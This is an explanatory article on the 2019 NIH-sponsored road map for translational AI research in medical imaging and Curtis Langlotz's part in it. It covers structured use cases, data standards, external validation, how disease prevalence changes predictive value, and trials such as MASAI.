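# Curtis Langlotz and the 2019 road map for translational research on AI in medical imaging

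## What was the 2019 road map, and what was Langlotz's part in it?

*A Road Map for Translational Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2019) is an eleven-page paper in the Journal of the American College of Radiology (JACR). Bibb Allen, Steven Seltzer, Curtis Langlotz and eleven co-authors wrote it after a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and the journal put it online on 28 May 2019. Its subject is translational research, the work that turns a laboratory method into something safe and useful in patient care. Machine learning for medical images was advancing fast in universities and companies, and its results were reaching ordinary clinics more slowly. The authors wanted to close that gap, and they set four priorities:

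1. Write structured use cases. These are machine-readable specifications of one clinical task for AI, with its inputs, its outputs and the data needed to test and monitor it.
2. Find ways to share data for training and testing algorithms, so that they hold up in widespread practice and carry less unintended bias.
3. Build tools for validating algorithms and monitoring their performance, partly to make regulatory approval easier.
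4. Develop standards and common data elements, so that AI tools fit into the systems clinics already use. A common data element is a defined question with a fixed set of permitted answers, which lets different systems record a finding in the same way.

The authors' larger aim was to grow what they called an "ecosystem", in which radiologists, their professional societies, researchers, developers and regulators would work together. Physics World's *The top four priorities for AI research in medical imaging* quotes them calling this "key to translating foundational AI research to clinical practice".

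### Radiology and imaging AI

A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and reports the findings to the doctor who requested them. In slides for the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society of US radiologists, McGinty (2018) showed interpretation as one step in a longer cycle: a physician refers the patient, someone decides whether imaging is appropriate and schedules it, staff choose the scanning protocol and run the machine, and the radiologist reads the images and communicates the result. The accumulated records can then be used for data mining.

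In an interview with Thomas (2024), in *Clinical translation of machine learning for medical imaging*, Langlotz, who still reads chest X-rays two shifts a week, described how much material radiologists have to review. A single CT sequence has about a hundred slices, an examination typically has several sequences, and the radiologist has to compare them with the patient's earlier scans. An MRI examination may have twenty or more sequences. The abnormalities can be extremely subtle.

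Imaging AI does parts of this work. Detection software marks suspicious spots, for instance a possible nodule in a lung. Triage software moves scans that look urgent to the front of the radiologist's queue. Other programs trace the outline of an organ or a tumour (segmentation) and calculate its size. Image enhancement software works at an earlier stage, removing noise or reconstructing a usable picture from the scanner's raw data, in some cases so that the patient can receive less radiation. Newswise's *NIH and radiology societies map path for translational research on AI* (2019) summarises the road map's argument that most attention went to computers that help interpret images, but that researchers were working on every stage, from the decision to order a scan to the management of a department's workflow.

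The excitement in those years was about deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn to recognise patterns from examples. In 2012, researchers entered deep learning software in the ImageNet contest, which tests how well software recognises objects in photographs. Error rates dropped sharply and kept dropping; the human rate is about 5%. Radiology already had older and simpler software. At the start of 2018, Allen told Loria of the magazine Radiology Today that departments were using several forms of "AI-lite", including computer-aided detection of cancer and automatic outlining of organs. Deep learning algorithms were not yet in widespread clinical use.

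A model needs more than training before a clinic can use it. Developers collect images, have experts label them, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. A good test score applies only to patients and scanners like those in the collection. The next step is external validation, which means testing the model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. To sell it as a medical device in the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The hospital then has to connect the software to its scanners, image archive and reporting system so that results appear where the radiologist is working, and someone has to keep measuring its performance as patients and equipment change. Foundational research, which is work on the methods themselves, mostly concerns the early steps, and Allen, Langlotz and their co-authors wrote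 about the rest.

### The workshop of August 2018

The workshop took place on 23 and 24 August 2018 on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The NIH's National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) convened it. The Academy for Radiology and Biomedical Imaging Research, the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) co-sponsored it. The meeting was free and open to the public.

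NIBIB wanted answers to three questions, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie published before the workshop in *NIBIB teams with radiology societies on AI workshop*. The first was what scientific and technological hurdles remained before imaging AI would be robust enough for clinical use, in its quality, reproducibility and trustworthiness. The second was how the field could close these gaps and get past obstacles such as the "walls" around databases. The third was how AI would improve the value of medical imaging in healthcare overall. The four priorities of the JACR paper directly address the first two questions. They address the third less directly, mainly through the call for use cases, since a clinician who writes one has to name a problem worth solving before anyone builds a tool for it.

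The ACR's advance notice, *ACR Data Science Institute co-sponsoring NIH workshop to produce research roadmap*, described a single road map covering both foundational and translational needs, but the meeting produced two papers. The subject divides naturally, because a laboratory inventing a better reconstruction method and a hospital installing a finished product need different things from different people. The papers were also split by institution. The foundational paper appeared in Radiology, which the RSNA owns, with Langlotz, an RSNA board liaison, as lead author. The translational paper appeared six weeks later in the ACR's journal, led by Allen, who was chief medical officer of the ACR's Data Science Institute.

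The companion paper was published on 16 April 2019 and had twelve authors, including Langlotz and Allen. RSNA's *Radiology Publishes Roadmap for AI in Medical Imaging* (2019) lists its five research priorities. The authors asked for new ways to reconstruct images from a scanner's source data, and for automated labelling, in which software extracts the diagnosis from a written report so that no expert has to annotate each image by hand. They wanted machine learning methods made for clinical images, including models already trained on such images and techniques for training one model across several hospitals with less exchange of data between them. They also wanted systems that can explain their advice to their users, and validated methods for removing patients' identities from images so that institutions can share them. They were concerned with fairness between institutions too, and said they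 wanted generalizable algorithms and not "just those that serve communities with a wealth of AI researchers", a passage quoted in Ridley's *The 5 things radiology needs to speed up AI use* (2019). Generalizability, meaning how well an algorithm's performance holds up with new patients, scanners and imaging protocols, is also the stated purpose of data sharing in the JACR paper, so the two documents overlap most here.

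### Langlotz's role

Langlotz co-chaired the workshop with Allen, according to Newswise's *NIH and major radiology societies release findings on accelerating advances in AI* (2019), and was lead author of the companion paper on foundational research. On the translational road map, published in JACR, Allen was the first of fourteen authors and Langlotz the third. The four priorities are therefore the group's recommendations, drawn from a public meeting, and the author order does not show that any of them was Langlotz's idea.

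Langlotz took his first AI class as a Stanford undergraduate in the early 1980s and went on to earn a master's degree and a doctorate in the subject. At the time, he told Thomas, ideas about AI's effect on medicine were "very abstract and distant". In some of his earliest radiology research, he studied whether digital image archives, then new, were worth their cost. By 2019 he was a professor of radiology and biomedical informatics at Stanford, where he ran the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging. He was also the radiology department's associate chair responsible for information systems.

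When the JACR paper appeared, the sponsors issued a joint release through Newswise (2019). In it, Langlotz said the companion paper had given a road map for foundational machine learning research, but for patients to benefit, "novel algorithms must be evaluated and deployed in a safe and effective manner". The new paper offered guidance for that second stage. He added, without hedging, that the two road maps together showed how AI would transform radiologists' work and improve care throughout the clinical environment.

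His remarks on the companion paper six weeks earlier had a different emphasis. He said in the RSNA release that the scientific challenges of AI in medical imaging were profound but "quite different from those facing AI generally". In a later interview with Thomas, he explained that computer vision outside medicine was developed on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas one CT slice is many times larger and the software must search a hundred slices for something much less obvious than a dog or a cat. This difference was also his main argument, in a 2019 editorial, against the view that computers would soon replace radiologists. He later estimated that radiologists' fear of replacement had peaked at about that time, which is useful context for a document in which radiologists' societies describe AI as a tool for radiologists.

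### Why translation lagged

In the May 2019 release, Allen said translation had been slower than foundational research because the profession must ensure that AI is "useful, safe, effective and easily integrated into existing radiology workflows" before using it in routine care. Those requirements don't explain why so few algorithms were meeting them, but the four priorities point to some of the reasons. Developers lacked varied data and precise descriptions of the tasks clinicians wanted done, nobody had good tools for checking performance across many sites, and finished products were hard to integrate with hospital systems.

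Three days after the road map appeared, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a former director of the Google Brain deep learning project, made a similar observation about slow adoption. He told an RSNA course that AI was having a huge impact on radiology research but that its clinical adoption appeared to be slow, as AuntMinnie reported in *Ng details key steps for the adoption of AI in radiology* (2019).

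Some of the difficulty can lie in the model itself. A brittle model performs well on data like its training data but fails on other data. The JACR authors expected this kind of problem. In a passage that Physics World quotes, they wrote about performance varying between patient populations, equipment manufacturers and scanning protocols, and they wanted developers and regulators to receive that information from clinical use.

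None of the four priorities deals with money. An algorithm can be well specified, validated and integrated and still go unused because no one will pay for it. A hospital that buys a detection tool must also pay for installation and upkeep, and whether it earns or saves anything in return depends on how insurers pay for scans and on whether the tool saves time. Research priorities could hardly have settled this, and a workshop convened by a research agency was perhaps an unlikely place to try, but the omission means that the road map is not a full account of the obstacles to bringing AI from the laboratory into the clinic. In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which addressed buyers as well as developers.

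### What a consensus document can establish

People from government, industry, universities and the radiology societies wrote the two road maps. Krishna Kandarpa, who directed research sciences and strategic directions at NIBIB, co-wrote both. The JACR paper is a good record of what well-placed people with different interests agreed was missing in 2018. Their agreement matters when the remedy is a shared standard, because a standard is useless unless manufacturers and hospitals both adopt it.

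The paper is weaker evidence that the remedies would work, because it summarises the conclusions of a meeting. It could not show that an algorithm built from a structured use case would perform better than one built without it, or that monitoring would catch failures in time to protect patients. Those claims would need testing. The choice of priorities also depended on who took part. According to Newswise, the authors wanted radiologists to lead in choosing where AI development matters most. This is reasonable, since radiologists know the work, but one would also expect radiologists' societies to recommend it. The NIH's description of the authorship does not mention patients' groups or the hospital managers who sign the contracts, and they might have ranked the problems differently.

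How much weight a consensus deserves depends partly on how it was reached, and methods vary widely. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs*, which deals with low- and middle-income countries, discloses that it rests on one two-hour workshop in February 2025, with four speakers, an audience of about forty and thirty-five minutes of panel discussion. The NIH meeting had a much firmer base, since it lasted two days and was backed by a federal institute and three national organisations. Its conclusions were not binding, though, and the FDA, the manufacturers and the hospitals were free to ignore them. When the paper came out, Mitchell Schnall of the Academy, one of the sponsors, said that realising AI's potential in imaging would take "a true public-private partnership", with the road map as a first step.

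## Which tasks should imaging AI do, and how should it fit into radiologists' work?

The first and fourth of the road map's priorities depend on each other. A structured use case specifies what results an algorithm must produce, and a hospital's other software can use those results only if their format is set in advance. Whoever writes the use case therefore has to define the format of the results as well as the clinical task.

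### Inside a structured use case

In a passage that Physics World quotes, Allen, Langlotz and their co-authors wrote that descriptions of clinical tasks should "go beyond narratives and flowcharts". They wanted the descriptions to be machine-readable, with standard inputs, the relevant clinical guidelines, and outputs that other hospital software can read. Standard inputs would let the same algorithm run on the scanner, on a hospital server or in the cloud. Each description would also specify what data to collect after installation, so the developer could learn how the algorithm performed on real patients.

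The ACR had begun this work before the road map appeared. In October 2018, two months after the workshop, its Data Science Institute released 50 use cases, free to developers, as Radiology Business reported in *ACR's Allen on why AI use cases are so important to radiology*. *Radiologists' role in developing AI tools for clinical use* (2018) describes how ten panels of clinical experts chose the proposals they thought most valuable, and how an authoring system named TOUCH-AI converted the narratives and flowcharts into structured data.

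One entry in the library, the American College of Radiology's *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Chest Radiograph*, shows how the parts fit together. The clinical problem is that radiologists miss lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on chest X-rays taken for other reasons. Ribs, blood vessels and the heart can hide the nodules. In studies the panel cites, radiologists saw roughly 20–30% of nodules only in retrospect.

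The narrative describes three imaginary patients. One is a 45-year-old man with a cough and fever, whose doctor suspects pneumonia. On his X-ray, the algorithm marks an irregular nodule at the top of his right lung, partly behind the first rib. The radiologist confirms that it is new and recommends a CT scan. In the workflow that follows, the X-ray goes to the AI engine and to the PACS, the system in which hospitals store and view images. The engine sends an annotated copy back to the PACS, and an icon may appear on the radiologist's worklist.

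In the data for building and testing the algorithm, the patients are adults, the nodules measure 5 to 40 mm, and a CT scan within a month of the X-ray has to confirm each nodule. The panel wanted extra examples of nodules that people tend to overlook, such as those under 1 cm or behind the heart. The input is a chest X-ray taken from any of several listed angles and stored in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. The output is eight coded answers. The first is a box around the suspected nodule with the probability that it is real, and the others give its density, size, shape, margin, location, growth and probability of malignancy.

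The use case lacks two things that the road map asked for. It names no clinical guideline, so the recommendation for a CT scan rests on the radiologist's judgment. It also lists no data to collect once the algorithm is in service. The American College of Radiology (ACR) seems to have left that data collection to its registries, shared databases in which many sites record the same data. *Use Cases as Corner Stones* says that the ACR uses them to analyse how algorithms perform in the field.

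The coding is also flawed because it expresses the probability of malignancy on a scale from 0 to 1 but lists the unit as "percentage". A program could reasonably read 0.8 as 80% or as 0.8%.

### Common data elements and the interfaces that carry them

Each of those eight answers is a common data element with its own identifier in RadElement, a public dictionary that the ACR and the RSNA maintain. In *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements*, Mehdiratta, Duda and colleagues (2025) illustrate the need for such definitions with the abdominal aorta, part of the body's main artery, which doctors measure to look for dangerous swelling. A program might give its diameter as a number without specifying whether it is in millimetres or centimetres, or whether it describes the inside or the outside of the vessel. Nobody can safely combine figures from two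 programs that make different choices.

Once an AI result has a standard definition, it still has to reach the radiologist. Mehdiratta and colleagues built a working example at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, where an AI system measures the liver and spleen on CT scans to look for fatty liver disease. The team first wrote the data elements it needed and submitted them to RadElement, which published them in March 2023. After each scan, the AI system writes its measurements into a DICOM structured report, a file that pairs each label with a value. The hospital's existing commercial software reads the file and copies the values into the radiologist's report template, whose blank fields carry the same identifiers. Coloured overlays of the organs go to the PACS, where the radiologist can check what the software measured.

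The steps follow two profiles from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, an initiative that publishes instructions for using existing standards together. One covers the sequence from requesting an AI analysis to distributing the results, and the other covers how systems store and display them. FHIR is a separate standard for exchanging health records, and researchers have worked out how to express imaging findings in it with common data elements.

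Between May 2023 and February 2024, the Pennsylvania system analysed 3,920 scans and found fatty liver in 339 of them. This shows that the technical integration works in one large academic health system with its own informatics staff. The team expected faster reporting and fewer copying errors, but did not measure either.

Getting radiologists to adopt these tools seems to have been harder than developing them. In *Bending the Artificial Intelligence Curve for Radiology*, Kohli, Alkasab and colleagues (2019) already listed RadElement, a standard radiology vocabulary and a library of report templates among the two societies' tools. Six years later, Mehdiratta and colleagues still described common data elements as "underutilized" for getting AI results into reports.

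### A lung nodule, from scan to registry

In slides from October 2019, which are separate from the road map, Allen described a similar scheme using the example of lung cancer screening. An algorithm finds a 7 mm solid nodule on a screening CT, assigns it to Lung-RADS category 3, fills in the report and sends the same data to a registry. Lung-RADS, the ACR's set of categories for reporting lung cancer screening scans and recommending what to do next, provides the guideline that the chest X-ray use case lacks.

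On a patient's first screening scan, a solid nodule of at least 6 mm but less than 8 mm belongs in category 3, and the recommendation is another low-dose CT in six months. If a 7 mm solid nodule has appeared since an earlier scan, it belongs in category 4A, and the next scan should come after three months. The algorithm therefore needs the patient's previous scans as well as the current one. In a review of 9,148 screening examinations, reported by AuntMinnie, Mendoza and colleagues found that 3.9% of category 3 nodules were malignant, compared with 15.5% in category 4A.

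Suppose the algorithm records everything as common data elements: solid, 7, millimetres, first scan, category 3. The reporting software enters these values in the draft report, and the radiologist checks them against the images and signs. The registry receives the same values without anyone retyping them. The health record can use the category to schedule a reminder for six months later.

Suppose the size arrives as free text, in a sentence mentioning a small nodule of about 7 mm in the right upper lobe. The radiologist can understand the sentence, but the registry has no number to store, the reporting software cannot check the category against the size, and next year's software has no baseline for calculating growth. The gap is easy to overlook because the other fields still work.

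A registry needs the original measurements as well as the Lung-RADS category, because the rules for assigning categories change. The ACR revised the size thresholds for non-solid nodules in 2019, and *ACR Lung-RADS v2022* clarified how to determine growth. A registry can re-sort old cases under new rules only if it holds the measurements. Language models can now extract many of these values from free-text reports, so the problem is less severe than it was in 2019, but someone still has to check that the software extracted them correctly.

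### Should radiologists choose the tasks?

The road map's call for radiologists to take the lead echoed an argument Allen made in 2018. According to Radiology Business, he argued in part that most developers were working with individual radiologists, and that a tool made for one site might not suit patients elsewhere. That is a good reason to have a national specification, but it doesn't show who should write it.

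The use cases themselves offer a better argument. One includes an instruction to collect extra cases of nodules behind the heart, which people who read chest X-rays would know to do but a software engineer probably would not. An algorithm trained without those cases might do well on easy nodules but add little to what a radiologist already sees.

A profession may prefer tools that suit its own work. Allen was open about the ACR's interest. In *Radiologists' role in developing AI tools for clinical use*, he gave the programme's aims as improving patient care and increasing "the value of radiology professionals to their healthcare systems". These aims often coincide, but not always. A tool that let an emergency doctor safely rule out a collapsed lung without waiting for a radiologist might help patients without improving radiology's standing. The nodule use case mentions that algorithms could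 help in places without radiology expertise, yet a radiologist confirms or follows up the finding in all three of its patient stories.

The consultant Michael Cannavo made a blunter version of this complaint in AuntMinnie's *Can radiology AI save itself?*. He attributed much of the slow acceptance of AI to pushback from radiologists and others against early claims that it would replace them. He was writing about adoption, so this is only indirect evidence about how radiologists choose tasks. The lead author's institute also had an interest in the road map's first priority, which endorsed a kind of document the institute was already producing.

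The American College of Radiology (ACR) accepts proposals from outsiders for its library of AI use cases, to which more than 100 clinical experts have contributed. Its panels draw on several specialties and industries, according to BioSpace's *Landmark ACR Data Science Institute Use Cases Advance Medical Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. A patient-facing panel also produced *Patient Follow Up Radiology Recommendations*, a use case for making sure that patients have the further tests a report recommends. An estimated 60% of patients with incidental lung nodules are lost to follow-up, according to *ACR Offers Strategies to Address MRI Biopsy Needle Shortage*, an ACR news bulletin that also covers its lung registry.

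So the process is not closed, and it has produced at least one use case that starts after the radiologist has read the image. But a radiology society still appoints the panels and publishes the results. Radiologists seem the right people to say how a reading task works and where it goes wrong, but emergency doctors, family doctors and patients have as good a claim as they do to choose which tasks AI should take on.

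### Did developers and hospitals follow?

The library of use cases still exists as the American College of Radiology's *Define-AI Directory*, which sorts them by subspecialty and includes non-interpretive ones for business staff, technologists and population health. It is much less clear whether developers built products from them. The ACR has said that many FDA-cleared algorithms match its use cases, as AuntMinnie reported in *ACR Data Science Institute posts AI algorithm list*. A match is weak evidence, because a task like finding lung nodules is obvious enough that a company could choose it without reading a specification.

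According to Hughes's *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (2026), radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared, and had more than 1,000 by the end of 2025. Use has grown more slowly than the number of products. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) says that around 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, but gives no source. It also cites a 2024 ACR survey in which 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively but only 46% said the tools' overall accuracy met expectations.

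Payment is part of the explanation. Hughes writes that the US system "still pays for the study, not the algorithm", so a hospital receives the same fee for a CT scan whether or not software has analysed it. There were few exceptions in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* (2025) cites a study of the adoption of more than 500 FDA-approved AI devices, which focused on just 16 procedures with AI-specific billing codes.

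Hospitals that did buy several tools ran into the problem the fourth priority was meant to prevent. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Hardner, 2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT with a suspected nodule. One AI tool has written its findings into the PACS, a second has posted a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Each has its own definition of "urgent". The main source for this account is Lior Eshel, who has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem because his company sells a platform for combining such tools. Langlotz, who has no such product to sell, described much the same problem in July 2026. He told Hardner in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that as new tools arrive, "radiologists become the primary mode of integrating all of those things on the desktop".

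### Marking findings or drafting reports

In the same interview, Langlotz questioned a kind of tool described in many of the early use cases. He said detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down because radiologists have to track down every detection and work out which ones are false. Radiologists must do the reading anyway, so checking the software's detections is extra work, and where disease is rare, many of them will be false alarms. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who considers himself an AI optimist, described the same problem. "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI," he told Issue Number One.

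Langlotz was more hopeful about software that drafts the report. He compared it to programs that listen to a clinic visit and write the doctor's notes. He said that not having to start from a blank page saved "quite a bit of time and cognitive effort".

The most detailed evidence comes from Northwestern University's hospitals in Illinois. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, built a model that drafts a report for any plain X-ray and introduced it in a 12-hospital system between November 2023 and April 2024. The draft was available within seconds as a template in the reporting software the radiologists already used, and they could edit it as they would a trainee's report.

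The team compared 11,980 readings in which radiologists used the draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had done shortly before they first tried it. The average time to document a study fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the difference. Radiologists who used the drafts were faster even though they made a median of roughly one edit for every three words in the chest drafts.

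Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or the quality of the text. Corrections after signing were about equally rare, at 17 with the model and 16 without it. These results are reassuring about ordinary errors but less so about rare, serious ones, because only 400 of the rated reports involved the model.

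The study was not randomised, and it covered one health system that had developed the tool itself. At most about two dozen radiologists supplied the readings with AI drafts, and more than 80% of those readings were chest X-rays. Huang and colleagues note that saving seconds per report may not raise productivity over months. Results also varied widely between radiologists. Some gained as much as 40%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Northwestern Medicine Develops Own Generative AI Tool for Radiology*. In a different study of AI drafts, described in Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, one reader who distrusted the drafts became slower.

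Later results are consistent with Langlotz's view. The Northwestern group estimated a saving of 5.7 minutes per CT report in early 2025, as AuntMinnie reported in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from AI drafts produced reports that averaged 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. A tired radiologist may approve a fluent draft that omits something, and RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* (2026) lists this risk alongside invented findings.

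The Northwestern study also complicates the case against triage. The team used the text of the drafts to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. In 97,651 X-rays, the system raised 78 flags, about one a day, and 56 were correct. It caught 24 of the 33 cases it should have. Because it used the draft's wording on severity and on tubes already in place, it could ignore collapses that doctors already knew about or that did not matter. The system ran without alerting anyone, so nobody knows whether the flags would have helped. Still, the results suggest that the burden Langlotz described depends on how selective a triage tool is.

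The American College of Radiology reached a similar judgment in a 2026 column for members, saying that the first generation of AI software "often fell short of the marketing hype" and offered limited benefits "like simple triage". It placed its hopes in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, and singled out the Northwestern study. It warned that radiologists would have to become good at proofreading, and left open whether the new tools would deliver the benefits that earlier products had not.

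These models fit awkwardly into the 2019 scheme. A structured use case describes one task with coded answers, while Northwestern's model drafts free-text reports on every part of the body. Its success is consistent with the road map in one respect, since it succeeded partly because it worked inside the software radiologists already had open. But if it described a 7 mm nodule, a person or another program would have to extract the measurement from the text before a registry could use it.

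## How can a hospital tell whether an algorithm will work on its own patients?

Northwestern developed its drafting model and tested it in the same health system. A hospital in another state might get different results because its patients and scanners would differ. The road map addressed this problem through data sharing, its second priority, and validation tools, which were part of its third. In the release that Newswise carried, Allen mentioned validation at multiple sites as one way to get more algorithms into clinical use.

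### Why results change from one hospital to the next

Sometimes a hospital's patients differ from those whose scans were used to train the algorithm. A cancer centre sees many people with large tumours, so a training set drawn from its scans may include few of the small ones seen in a community hospital. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) reports that models trained mostly on North American and European scans scored 3–5% lower at outlining tumours in patients from sub-Saharan Africa.

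Scanners and protocols matter too, even when the patient is the same. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) reviews radiomics, which calculates hundreds of numerical features, such as texture, from each scan. In one experiment it describes, researchers measured 93 features on five CT systems. When they repeated a scan on the same system, 97.1% of the features were repeatable, but none agreed closely between systems. In a study of liver tumours, only 11% of features stayed stable when researchers varied the radiation dose and the way the computer reconstructed the images. Slice thickness had the largest effect. Deep learning models don't rely on these hand-designed features and may tolerate more variation, but they use the same pixels, so differences between scans may still affect them.

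A model can also rely on a clue that predicts disease only where it was trained. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, who cannot leave their beds. Portable images look slightly different, so a model can score well by recognising the machine. That clue doesn't help at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone on the ward.

Unrepresentative data can bias an algorithm in ways that its overall score doesn't reflect. Suppose 90% of the diseased patients in a test set belong to one group and 10% to another. An algorithm that finds 92% of the cases in the first group and 70% in the second would still find about 90% overall. At a hospital that mainly serves the second group, it would miss nearly 30% of cases.

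In 2020, Langlotz and two Stanford colleagues, Amit Kaushal and Russ Altman, studied where American training data came from. They searched five years of papers for deep learning algorithms that used data from US patients for image-based diagnosis in radiology and other specialties, such as dermatology. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reports that 56 of the 74 studies they found had at least one group of patients whose location the team could identify. California supplied patients to 22 of these 56 studies, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14. Thirty-four states supplied none. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), about 60% of the studies with identifiable locations used patients from only those three states.

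The count covers studies rather than patients, and a state is a crude proxy for the things that affect an algorithm's performance. A large Californian hospital may have a more varied population than a small one in Iowa. The team did not test whether the algorithms did worse in the missing states, and Altman said that researchers still needed to find out how much the imbalance mattered and whether removing it was worth considerable investment. Kaushal raised a problem that better testing would not fix: researchers with data from three states will tend to study the diseases common there, and problems elsewhere "won't even be on my radar".

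### How disease rates change the meaning of an alarm

An algorithm's alarms can become much less reliable even if it reads every scan as well as it did in the laboratory. Three measures help explain why. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the algorithm flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct, which is what a radiologist looking at a flagged scan wants to know.

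A hypothetical algorithm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers test it on 1,000 scans, half of them from people with the disease. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease.

| | Test set, 50% diseased | Clinic, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 50 |
| True alarms | 450 | 45 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 5 |
| People without the disease | 500 | 950 |
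| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500, or 90% | 45 of 140, or 32% |

The algorithm has not deteriorated. There are simply far more healthy people in the clinic, and a tenth of them set off a false alarm. For any disease rate (prevalence), the formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

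The same arithmetic makes a negative result more reassuring. In the clinic, 855 of the 860 people without an alarm are healthy, or 99.4%.

A hospital can often reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags a scan, but the software will then miss more disease. If a stricter setting gave 98% specificity and 80% sensitivity, the clinic would have only 19 false alarms, and 68% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss ten cases instead of five. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how dangerous a missed case is and who has to deal with the false alarms.

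Developers have good reason to put so much disease in a test set, since a sample with 5% prevalence would need ten times as many scans to include the same number of diseased patients. But a buyer would be wrong to expect the predictive value from such a test to hold in the clinic, where the disease is less common.

### A ladder of evidence

The first step is an internal test, on images that the developers held back from training. It shows that the model has learned something beyond the individual training images, provided that the two sets are separate, which they often aren't. If slices from one patient's scan are in both sets, the model may recognise the patient. Pozzi and colleagues describe a subtler mistake, in which researchers create extra examples of a rare disease before they split the data. In one demonstration, this produced a score of 0.90 on random data, where guessing scores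 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Many studies don't test their algorithms on outside data. Almudaimeegh and colleagues looked at 28 studies that classified brain tumours. Nineteen reported accuracy above 98% on popular public collections, but only four of the 28 did any external validation.

External validation, the second level of testing, uses data from other institutions, so it can reveal problems with new patients and scanners. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports on a review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng of 86 externally validated algorithms. Seventy (81%) were less accurate on the outside data than on their developers' own, including 21 (24%) that were substantially less accurate. A hospital shown only internal results should therefore expect somewhat lower accuracy on its own patients.

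Allen's slides from October 2019 cite a review of 516 studies of AI for diagnosis from medical images. Only 31 of the studies, or 6%, included external validation, and none of those 31 combined several institutions, prospectively collected data and a sample of patients like those a clinic would see.

In their 2026 review, Almudaimeegh and colleagues found independent external or cross-dataset validation in 15 of 117 studies of brain tumour MRI, or 13%. This doesn't show that the share has doubled since 2019, because the earlier review covered diagnosis across medical imaging, while the later one covers only brain tumour MRI, includes software that outlines tumours, and relied on one reviewer to select and assess the studies. In other reviews from 2026, the share with external validation varied widely by field. It was 2 of 61 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*,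 11 of 40 in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* and 53% in *Artificial intelligence in spine care*. At the least, many studies still lacked external validation seven years after the road map, and in some fields nearly all did.

External validation usually uses old scans, and nobody acts on the results. A reader study, the third rung, brings in the people who will use the software. Radiologists typically read the same cases with and without it to show whether it helps or misleads them. But they know that no patient depends on their answers, and the cases often include far more disease than they would see on a normal working day. A radiologist who expects to find cancer in half of the scans may respond to an alarm differently from one who expects it in one in a hundred.

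### The MASAI trial

A prospective trial follows patients from enrollment, and if it randomly assigns them to AI or standard care, it can show what the software changes. The best example in imaging is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work.

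The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The plausible range ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the method passed fairly narrowly. The press release reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

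The case for the AI method is stronger on sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, and standard screening found 262. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Researchers can't yet tell these apart from the trial results, but later screening rounds should help.

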